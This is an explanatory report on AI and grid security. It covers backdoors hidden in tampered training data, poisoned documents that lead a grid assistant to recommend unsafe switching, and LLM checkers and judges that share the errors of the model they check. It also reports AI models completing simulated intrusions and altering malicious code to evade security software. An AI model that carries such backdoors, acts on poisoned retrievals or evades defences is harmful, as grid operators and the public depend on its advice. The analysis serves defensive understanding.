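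This result suggests caution about relying on GENCO after a storm has taken out dozens of lines, when engineers might most want a fast answer. It doesn't mean that GENCO would fail whenever a single line went out of service, since that is a much smaller change than moving to another grid. Engineers could reduce the risk by using the neural network to search many scenarios and then running the ones it flags as dangerous on conventional software, which would catch false alarms. They would also need to run a sample of the scenarios it had passed, to find dangerous ones wrongly classified as safe.

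An attacker could create a similar weakness on purpose. Thapa and colleagues describe how someone who tampers with training data can hide a backdoor, a fault that appears only under particular conditions. A forecasting model might work normally except during a rare combination of temperature and wind, and it would pass the buyer's tests if the test data didn't include that combination. Testing on old data offers little protection because the attacker can choose conditions that the data is unlikely to cover.

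### Plausible advice from a corrupted document

Language models sometimes invent statements, known as "hallucinations", and the designers of grid assistants have tried to prevent this. GridMind takes its numbers from established software. Genie finds relevant documents and then bases its answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe this as a common way to reduce hallucinations.

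Retrieval is only as reliable as the documents it draws on. In a hypothetical grid scenario from Thapa and colleagues, a corrupted document leads an assistant to recommend unsafe switching, and the advice is convincing because it appears to follow procedure. The attacker might instead tamper with the model through an update. Other software may then reuse the false information, which makes the problem harder to contain, and it may be unclear whether the vendor or the operator should fix it.

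References don't fully solve this problem. If Genie cited a corrupted procedure, an operator who checked the reference would find the same wrong instruction. The operator would need to compare the procedure with a copy that the attacker couldn't reach, and few people would do that during an emergency.

Simulating the recommendation first would often help. If closing a breaker would overload a line, GridMind's calculation software should show it. But suppose the attacker had changed the line's limit in a bulletin from 500 megawatts to 800. If the simulation took its limit from that bulletin, it would correctly calculate a flow of 700 megawatts but report no overload, even though the flow would be dangerously above the real limit.

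Thapa and colleagues recommend verifying where information comes from and restricting what the assistant can do without approval. Digital signatures would help verify a document, but not if the attacker controlled the supplier's release system, as in the second attack on LiteLLM.

There is little evidence about how likely any of this is. Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources for their survey. They linked 157 to new capabilities for attack or defence but only 23 to the spread of AI failures between systems, and they describe the evidence on that spread as comparatively sparse. Their scenario describes how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is.

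### Would a second model catch the mistake?

An operator might ask a second AI model to check the first. This would work well if the two made unrelated mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different language models make the same mistakes.

The researchers used two public collections of AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. If the models had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed fairly rarely.

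| Collection | Models | Expected agreement at random | Actual average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 33.3% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Buying the second model from a different company would therefore remove only a little of the overlap. A Google model and one from a company called Writer both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

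More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are now old, and today's are much more accurate. The study can't show whether the pattern has continued, but if it has, newer models make fewer mistakes and have a larger share of them in common.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models, or people, would agree more often than random guessing predicts. This makes it harder to tell from these agreement rates why models agree. It matters less to an operator who wants a second opinion, because a second model won't catch a mistake it shares with the first, whatever the reason.

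The rates also cover only part of the risk. The chance that a mistake gets past the second model is

P(missed) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given first wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

Kim and colleagues' agreement rates are estimates of the last term. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, their errors are unrelated, and they choose among three wrong answers at random, they give the same wrong answer on 0.33% of questions. If the second model instead fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and the two agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of all questions, nine times as often. The 10% and the half are invented to illustrate how much shared errors can weaken a check.

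The same problem affects testing. Kim and colleagues also had some models judge others, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right when it had made the same mistake. A utility that used one language model to evaluate another before buying it could therefore overestimate its accuracy.

None of these tests involved a power grid. In another test from the same research, 20 models rated job applicants and their errors were again strongly correlated, but answering exam questions and rating CVs are not much like making a switching decision. Grid assistants often use language models to choose a calculation and explain its result, and the models' errors in that work might overlap more or less than their errors on exam questions.

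Even two models whose training had nothing in common could fail together if they used the same information. Both would accept false but consistent readings, and both could repeat a corrupted procedure. A good check therefore needs a different source, such as a protected meter, a separately stored copy of the manual or a phone call to someone at the substation, as well as a different method.

Organisations also share models with each other. Neighbouring grid operators watch each other's systems, and one may notice a problem the other has missed, but this is less likely if both use the same model. GridFM's partners include the New York grid operator and several utilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*, and more than 150 organisations have contributed to the wider effort. So many contributors may find more of the model's faults before anyone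 relies on it, but any fault they miss could affect many organisations' plans.

Independent checks use up some of the time the AI saves. An operator doesn't need to phone a substation about every maintenance request, since an engineer can usually correct the error later if Genie misreads a routine one. It makes more sense to reserve the slower checks for recommendations that would switch equipment or change its limits, where a mistake could be hard to undo.

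## Attacks on internet-connected energy and water equipment

An attacker who can send commands directly to grid equipment does not need to deceive an AI assistant. Hackers first caused a blackout this way in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Months earlier, they had broken into three regional electricity companies and stolen passwords that eventually gave them access to the control systems. On the afternoon of the attack, they opened breakers at dozens of substations. A US government team that later interviewed the companies' staff reported that about 225,000 customers lost power.

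The outages lasted up to about six hours. The hackers had also damaged the equipment that let control rooms operate the substations remotely, so staff drove out and closed the breakers by hand. The breakers still worked, so closing them restored power. POWER cites this attack and another on Ukraine's grid in 2016 as proof that hackers can cause outages. Both attacks happened years before language models could write useful code.

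The 2015 attack, a useful benchmark for later ones, cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours each, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The Iberian blackout, which involved no attack, affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in some places.

### Thirty Polish sites with the same weaknesses

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, written by one of Poland's national response teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

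Each farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff and that the local distribution company monitors and controls remotely. Every substation had a FortiGate, a device that acts as a firewall and lets staff log in remotely. All of these devices accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Some had also had serious known flaws, sometimes for long periods.

The attackers reset the FortiGates to factory settings, which erased much of the evidence, so CERT Polska can't say exactly how they got in. It notes that companies in this industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites. If these companies did, one stolen password could have given the attackers access to many farms.

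Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had its default password. At some sites, however, the computer that displays the substation's status had a different password, which the attackers tried and failed to crack, and those computers were not damaged. Giving each site its own password is a simple way to prevent one stolen password from exposing every site.

The attackers disabled the remote terminal units that linked the substations to the distribution companies, along with other communications equipment and, in two cases, protection relays. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating. Korkali and colleagues likewise assumed that power equipment keeps running after it loses contact in the simulations where more communication made a grid more robust. If the farms had shut down whenever they lost contact, the same attack would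 have removed all their output at once.

CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to stop the farms from generating electricity, but analyses indicate that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Distribution companies also typically require the connection to a farm to pass through a simple serial link, which makes it harder to use a hacked farm to attack the company's network.

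### Two heat and power plants

Intruders were in the large heat and power plant's network long before December. CERT Polska found signs of them between March and July 2025 and again late in the year, although it couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible both times. The intruders stole data and were particularly interested in the industrial control systems.

On 29 December the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys data. Antivirus software didn't recognise it, but another security program detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 computers where it had already started to run. They tried again the same day with a slightly different version, which also failed.

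CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed months later that hackers had also reached a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. Until that disclosure, the attack appeared to have damaged communications without stopping any generation. The hackers shut down the plant's steam turbine and the system that treats its process water, so it could no longer produce electricity and heat together. Staff responded quickly, the outage was short and residents kept their heating.

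The attackers had entered through a private APN, a section of a mobile phone network reserved for one customer's devices. A private APN is supposed to be separate from the public internet, but a configuration error let any device on this one contact any other. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use this route. Its surveys suggest that the same error is common in Poland, and it thinks many organisations abroad have made it too. A utility can therefore have this weakness even if none of its controllers are on the internet.

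AI is known to have played only a small part in the Polish attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in the wiper used against the manufacturer, because the function's style didn't match the rest of the program and some of its comments made no sense. The function was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was much slower than overwriting the whole file. CERT Polska's analysis of the wiper from the energy sites doesn't mention AI.

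Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely overlapped with that of the group Berserk Bear. The security companies ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, according to the encyclopedia entry *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, although ESET had only medium confidence. Western governments link both groups to Russian intelligence, but to different agencies, so the disagreement is mostly about which part of the Russian state carried out the attacks.

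### Attacks and warnings in 2026

Four further events in 2026 drew attention to hackers and industrial equipment. What investigators have confirmed varies a lot.

| Event | Effect | Attribution | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on exposed PLCs in the United States | Disruption at an unspecified number of organisations | US agencies publicly blame hackers affiliated with Iran | Not established |
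| Minnesota water systems, 26–27 July | More than 30 systems affected, one plant stopped for about 90 minutes | Intelligence agencies think Iran is likely, but their view is preliminary | Not established |
| British power plant, July | A small generator affected, reportedly offline for four days | Iran suspected | Not established |
| Siemens S7 controllers, warning of 19 August | Reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed disruption | None | US agencies say hackers used AI to write scripts |

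The attacks in the US took place during a conflict with Iran that began in February. On 7 April, the FBI, CISA and NSA published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which warned that hackers were exploiting PLCs connected to the internet. *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the victims included local governments as well as water and energy organisations. According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, only some of the intrusions at water utilities caused disruption.

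The agencies updated their warning on 22 July, four days before the attacks in Minnesota began. They added advice on how to detect malicious changes to a controller's code. CISA (2026) said the update also covered newly observed targets.

In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, workers discovered the problem early on the Monday. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the water plant, according to Straight Arrow News' *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota's water*. The town's water tower supplied homes in the meantime. In Plymouth, hackers disrupted equipment at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, which communicated over a mobile network. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* reports that the city disconnected the affected systems and ran them by hand.

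The number of affected systems overstates the harm, because officials counted a system as "impacted" if they had confirmed malicious activity there, whether or not it lost service (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, 2026). They had no indication that anyone's water was unsafe to drink. Michigan also had nine affected systems, all of which kept operating safely, according to a state official in Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

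The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) describes a federal alert about cyberattacks in at least seven states. The effects included lost water pressure and flooding. The count later reached at least 12 states, according to sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

Workers in Braham had time to find a backup because a full water tower can supply a town for hours after the pumps stop. A power grid mostly lacks such a buffer and has to replace lost generation within seconds. Small plants can still fail harmlessly because other plants make up the difference, as apparently happened in Britain.

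The evidence that Iran attacked Minnesota is mostly circumstantial. Nobody demanded a ransom, the hackers caused disruption for its own sake, and Iran had recently shown an interest in American water systems. The security company Tenable also noticed similarities to CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officials told reporters they couldn't entirely rule out an impostor. President Trump denied that Iran was responsible and blamed incompetence in Minnesota's government.

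Even less is public about the British plant. According to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, unnamed sources told The Telegraph that the plant was shut down for four days. Energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". Nobody has published how the hackers got in, so we cannot say whether AI helped them.

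In November 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Congress that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", but warned that poorly protected systems could suffer devastating consequences, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Much bigger disruptions had just hit American banks and air travel, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to maintenance and technical changes. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that the FBI also found no sign of an attack.

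### Scripts written with AI

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 19 August 2026) makes the clearest official claim about AI. It reports that unidentified hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers in the United States, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The hackers used public scanning services to find controllers that were connected to the internet and out of date or otherwise poorly protected.

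The agencies think the hackers were refining their tools and studying possible targets so they could cause disruption later. A summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Some coverage claimed more than the advisory does, such as TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*, whose headline refers to hackers hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

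According to the advisory, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" that hackers need to develop working tools against industrial equipment. The advisory gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. Industrial controllers use specialised protocols that most hackers have never studied, and a language model can explain the public documentation and write code that follows it. Hackers who could previously attack only office computers might now be able to attack industrial equipment such as pumps.

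The time saved matters because attackers and defenders are often in a race. Suppose a flaw in a controller becomes public. An attacker needs A days to develop a tool that exploits it, and the utility needs P days to install a fix. The utility is exposed for P − A days, or not at all if it finishes first. The invented numbers below illustrate who loses most when AI speeds up the attacker.

| Utility installs the repair | Exposure if the tool takes 60 days | Exposure if the tool takes 1 day |
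|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | None | 29 days |
| After 180 days | 120 days | 179 days |
| Never | From day 60 onwards | From day 1 onwards |

A utility that repairs its equipment within a month used to be safe from this attacker but no longer is. One that never makes repairs would have been exposed anyway, and AI only makes that happen two months sooner. If the controller also has a default password, the attacker may not need to exploit a flaw.

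Minnesota seems closer to the last case. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, called the pattern "very low-hanging fruit" and said recent attacks had targeted small utilities whose exposed controllers had default passwords. Someone with modest skills could have found the exposed equipment without AI.

Attacks that use AI may not always depend on such obvious mistakes. A utility usually relies on a firewall to keep outsiders away from its equipment, but a firewall is software with flaws of its own. According to POWER, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system often used to run firewalls. An attacker with a similar model might be able to reach even carefully protected equipment.

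Faster attacks would also leave less time to notice intruders. At one Polish farm, hackers were changing settings on a computer three weeks before they damaged anything. The security company Palo Alto Networks, cited in POWER, claims that the fastest AI-assisted attackers now take 25 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, while the average company takes days to detect an intruder. Palo Alto Networks sells defences against these attacks, and stealing data is easier than learning how to disable a particular plant. But if attackers could learn that just as quickly, a utility would need software to stop them automatically, as software using decoy files did at the large Polish plant.

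Ten years after hackers switched off Ukrainian substations themselves, attackers are using AI to write some of their tools. None of the 2025 and 2026 attacks described here is known to have cut off electricity to as many customers as were affected in Ukraine, but this could change, since the hackers in the Siemens case were still preparing. The badly written function in the Polish wiper is weak evidence about what AI can do for attackers now, because models have become much better at programming since then.

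### Finding flaws before attackers do

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which 12 large technology companies use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, to find and repair serious software flaws. POWER reports that the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in code that automated tests had run five million times.

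Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it, and Mythos Preview can help with that too. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, which supports free software, said it and similar models were producing workable patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains part of the Linux operating system, was sceptical at first but has acknowledged that some AI-written patches were good. Anthropic promised to publish lessons and practical recommendations within 90 days, and the companies planned guidance for regulated industries.

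In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would use its Daybreak programme to expand access to the model and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A defender needs a model that will look for weaknesses, but an attacker would ask for much the same thing, so both companies have to decide whom to trust. A small water utility could easily be left out, since it may have nobody who knows how to use such a model.

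The advantage is also likely to be temporary. According to POWER, Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, expects that anyone who can pay for computing power will be able to launch sophisticated attacks, perhaps within months. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but AI companies tend to catch up with each other quickly. Glasswing therefore helps most with software whose owners can install fixes before attackers get comparable models.

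Glasswing probably wouldn't have helped Braham much, because repairing a controller's code still leaves it exposed if its owner never set a password. Anthropic announced the project on the same day that US agencies published their warning about exposed PLCs. Glasswing dealt with flaws so obscure that experts had missed them for decades, while the agencies were warning about controllers that anyone could find on the internet.

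### Why repairs take so long

Flaws in substation and power plant equipment can take months or years to repair after they are found, according to POWER, because an update may first need a planned shutdown, help from the vendor and a regulator's approval. Consumer software, by contrast, often updates itself overnight. Some of the delay is justified. The agencies advise owners of Siemens controllers to test every update on separate equipment before using it, and CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed what can happen when testing misses something.

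The Polish farms show that a repair can involve several steps, and that missing any one can leave equipment exposed. Most of the farms used a remote terminal unit whose maker had added a feature that checks whether new software is genuine, but three of the four software versions in use were too old to have it. Owners with the fourth version had to turn the feature on, and none had. Even with it on, an attacker could have bypassed the check through a flaw that the maker fixed only in a later version, which none of the farms had installed.

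Some old equipment may never get a security fix. IBTimes UK reports that the maker of controllers common at American water utilities has no patch for one known flaw. The owner then has to replace the controller or keep outsiders from reaching it.

More patches can temporarily increase the risk to computers that haven't installed them. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes that comparison quicker. If Glasswing leads to thousands of patches, a utility that needs six months to install each one could fall further behind, although everyone else would be safer.

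Disconnecting a controller from the public internet is usually faster than repairing it. CISA urged utilities to disconnect their controllers, change default passwords and use secure tools for remote access, none of which requires updating the controller's software. Yet many controllers were still exposed at the time of the Minnesota attacks, 110 days after the April warning.

Some utilities may have ignored the warning. Others may not realise that their systems are exposed, which the agencies say can happen when owners depend on contractors. A contractor may have set up the remote connection years ago. Some utilities also need the connection because it saves staff from driving to every pump. They would have to install a safer replacement before removing it, ideally as part of the wider separation of control and office networks that security rules recommend.

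### Who pays for the repairs

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, and many lack good defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Most of the cost of protecting a water system doesn't depend on how many people it serves, which puts small towns at a disadvantage. Suppose a security specialist costs $100,000 a year. A city with 100,000 customers could cover that by charging each one $1 a year. If Braham has about 700 customers, each would have to pay $143.

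Several towns could share a specialist, or the state could provide one. In Minnesota, for example, officials detected the first attack on a Sunday and alerted other towns with similar weaknesses. John Israel, the state's security chief, said this made the response faster.

A city-owned utility has to persuade elected officials to raise water bills, and the same money has to cover both security and repairs to leaking pipes. Private utilities in the United States generally need a regulator's permission to raise prices. The process can take many months, and the regulator may refuse to let customers pay for spending it considers unnecessary. Security spending is particularly hard to justify because, when it works, there is no visible result. A utility that can't recover the cost has to take the money from its owners or from other work, so it may put off replacing an old controller that still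 runs its pump.

The federal government could fill part of this gap, but the credit rating agency Fitch warned that cuts to federal cybersecurity resources could weaken defence and coordination, and that small public bodies were particularly vulnerable (The Bond Buyer, *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks*). Some experts quoted in the University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) also said that funding wasn't keeping up with the threat.

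*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attacks have increased support for minimum security standards and more money. Standards could help with the incentive problem, because a regulator that requires a utility to secure its controllers will find it harder to call the expense unnecessary. But a standard without funding would leave Braham with the same bill. A sensible minimum for small towns would therefore start with the cheapest measures, such as taking controllers off the public internet and replacing default passwords, before requiring new equipment.

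## How likely is an AI-enabled blackout costing $100 billion?

None of the attacks on energy and water systems in 2025 and 2026 came close to blacking out a large part of a country. AI companies still need to know whether their models could help someone do that, because several have promised extra safeguards for models that could contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack. In July 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* The report examines an AI-enabled attack on the US grid that causes $100 billion in economic damage.

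There is no reliable estimate of how likely such an attack is. GovAI's summary of the report doesn't give one, and other analysts' assessments range from "highly improbable" to "unnervingly plausible". It is easier to work out how big the attack would have to be and which obstacles AI could remove.

### How long the power would have to stay off

GovAI estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, or about $143 of damage per person per day. The US economy produces roughly $90,000 per person a year, or about $245 a day, so the estimate implies a loss of a little under 60% of normal output while the power is off. This seems reasonable. Some businesses would make up the lost work later, but spoiled food and damaged equipment would add to the cost.

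A flat daily rate is a simplification, since the sixth day without power is probably worse than the first, when many hospitals and phone masts still have backup power. But the rate is good enough for comparing blackouts of very different sizes.

| Blackout | People and duration | Person-days | Cost at $143 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 225,000 customers, up to 6 hours | 56,000 | $8 million |
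| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (no attack) | 50 million, up to 16 hours | 33 million | $4.8 billion |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million, about a week | 700 million | $100 billion |

GovAI describes its scenario as four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. Based on the Ukrainian figures, the blackout would affect about 444 times as many people and last 28 times as long, making it roughly 12,400 times as disruptive. This overstates the ratio somewhat, because the Ukrainian figures count customers and a customer is often a whole household. At 2.5 people per customer, the ratio would be about 5,000, which is still closer to four orders of magnitude than three.

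The Iberian row shows how much the disruption depends on duration. That blackout reached half as many people as GovAI's scenario, but even if everyone had waited the full 16 hours for power, it would have caused only about a twentieth of the disruption. An attacker who collapsed an entire region's grid would still have to keep the power off for much longer to match the scenario.

### Two ways to prolong a blackout

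GovAI analyses two routes to a week without power. In one, attackers physically damage critical grid equipment. Large transformers and generators are often built for a particular site and can take months to manufacture, so utilities keep few spares. But attackers would have to take control of the equipment and defeat its protective relays, and do so at many sites, because a grid keeps reserves to cover the loss of a few.

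The other route is to trigger a cascading failure and then sustain the blackout. Starting a cascade may take surprisingly little, since network models like those Buldyrev and colleagues built can collapse after a little extra damage. But a cascade leaves most equipment intact, so operators can restart the grid. In Ukraine, staff closed the breakers by hand within hours. To keep the power off for a week, attackers would have to continue disrupting repairs without the advantage of surprise, while engineers removed them from the network and switched to manual control.

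### Why GovAI points to operational capacity

On both routes, attackers appear to be limited mainly by operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI finds no narrow technical bottleneck on either route that an AI system could remove to make the whole attack much easier. An attacker needs people who can break into company networks, people who understand the equipment at each site and people who can predict how the grid will respond. An attacker with a tool that replaces one of these groups still needs the others.

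According to Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, the attackers spent six months learning how the operators worked, and then opened breakers at 30 substations. This work cut power to a small part of the country for at most six hours.

More targets also mean more chances of discovery. Let d be the chance that defenders discover the intruders at any one site before the attack, and n the number of sites. If one discovery is enough to alert everyone, then

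P(no discovery) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If an attack has a 10% chance of being discovered at each site, an attack on one site stays secret 90% of the time, but an attack on 50 sites stays secret only 0.5% of the time. This helps to explain why large attacks are so much harder than small ones. Better tools could make a large difference. If AI reduced the chance of discovery to 1% per site, an attack on 50 sites would stay secret about 61% of the time. The 10% and 1% figures are invented, and the calculation treats discovery at each site as independent. It also assumes that defenders share warnings quickly, which doesn't always happen.

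Michael Sulmeyer agrees that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit, but expects AI to ease it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, he gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, secrecy rules get in their way, and they can't assemble enough experts. He thinks AI agents will help most with the last of these.

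The war in Ukraine provides some support for this. An analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Just Security, found that Russian cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the attackers had used up their prepared tools. AI agents could work through an entire sector's targets in parallel without this decline. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably run by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Spying on 30 organisations is much easier than disabling 30 power stations at once, but the number of targets is already within the range that GovAI describes.

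The underlying disagreement is whether AI will remain a tool that expert teams use or start to replace those teams. GovAI's conclusion is strongest if people still have to direct the work at every site.

### What AI can do on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this partly with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

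AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished The Last Ones in later tests.

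Suppose an attacker targeted 50 industrial networks, each as easy as Cooling Tower, and the model's true success rate was 30%. One attempt at each would succeed against about 15, and ten attempts at each would succeed against about 49. A long run on AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's older Claude Opus models, so the 500 runs needed for ten attempts at each network would cost about $42,500 at that price. This would be very attractive to a state that would otherwise need a team of experts for each target, which supports Sulmeyer's argument.

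However, the ranges are easier to attack than real networks, which affects this calculation. AISI says they are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access to the network. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm, so retrying costs only money. At a real utility, the first failed attempt might alert the staff, who could then warn the other 49 utilities. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely, since 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

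Other tests have included some defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, leading models completed a "non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks. Some models altered their malicious code to get past security software on the target computer. This suggests that basic protection won't always stop them, although security software is easier to study and evade than a team of people looking for an intruder.

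Thapa and colleagues say that some AI-assisted techniques for attacking office computers may also work on industrial equipment, but that attackers still need to know the protocols, the physical process and the engineering of the particular site to use them effectively. Cooling Tower tests some of this knowledge on one network. It doesn't test whether a model can predict how hundreds of power plants will respond to a disturbance, or keep them from restarting for a week.

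These results weaken GovAI's case without overturning it. They suggest that AI can already do much of the work of a skilled intruder on a poorly defended network, but they provide little evidence about coordinating attacks across many defended networks, which GovAI considers the difficult part.

These abilities are also improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Safeguards on the best models may not keep these abilities from criminals for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that models anyone can download and modify were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. AISI warns that this gap doesn't predict when a downloadable model will match Mythos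 Preview's large jump in ability.

### A worm can reach many victims without a plan for each

In the same month, GovAI also published *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which studies malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and destroy or lock up data. A worm spreads through software that its victims share, so attacking another thousand companies takes almost no extra work. Operational capacity matters much less than it would in an attack on the grid.

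Halstead and Righetti do find a narrow technical bottleneck for worms, which they call an "elite exploit". It uses a flaw in very common software to run commands on a remote computer with high privileges, without anyone clicking on anything. Developing one is much harder than any other part of making a worm, in many cases at least ten times as hard.

In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and the makers of NotPetya had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. With modest changes, either worm could plausibly have caused about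 $100 billion of damage, the same amount as GovAI's week-long blackout.

To estimate how AI would change the risk, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. They asked respondents to imagine an AI model that anyone could download, that had no safeguards, and that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit. Under these assumptions, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Estimates of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

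The estimate depends on an ability that the respondents didn't expect for years, so it doesn't mean that AI has tripled the risk. The median expert predicted the ability for 2031 and the median superforecaster for 2029. They answered before Mythos Preview appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative. But Halstead and Righetti don't think the condition had been met when they published, because nobody had released a version of the model without strong safeguards. The survey was also small, with 17 to 21 people in each round, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

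Respondents generally thought that a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk, but several doubted it would be enough. That doubt is more pressing because four months is the lower end of the lag AISI measured between closed and downloadable models.

The two GovAI reports reach different conclusions about AI largely because a worm can spread through shared software, while attacking power stations takes some work specific to each one. This difference would shrink if grid equipment became more uniform. The 30 Polish wind and solar farms, for example, shared a brand of firewall, although spreading through their computers wasn't enough to turn off the power.

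### Why Lloyd's and CSIS are more alarmed

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers black out 15 states and Washington, DC. The attack leaves 93 million people without power, close to GovAI's figure, but Insurance Journal gives the cost as $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. At $143 per person per day, $243 billion is equivalent to about 18 days without power for all 93 million people, and $1 trillion to about 75 days.

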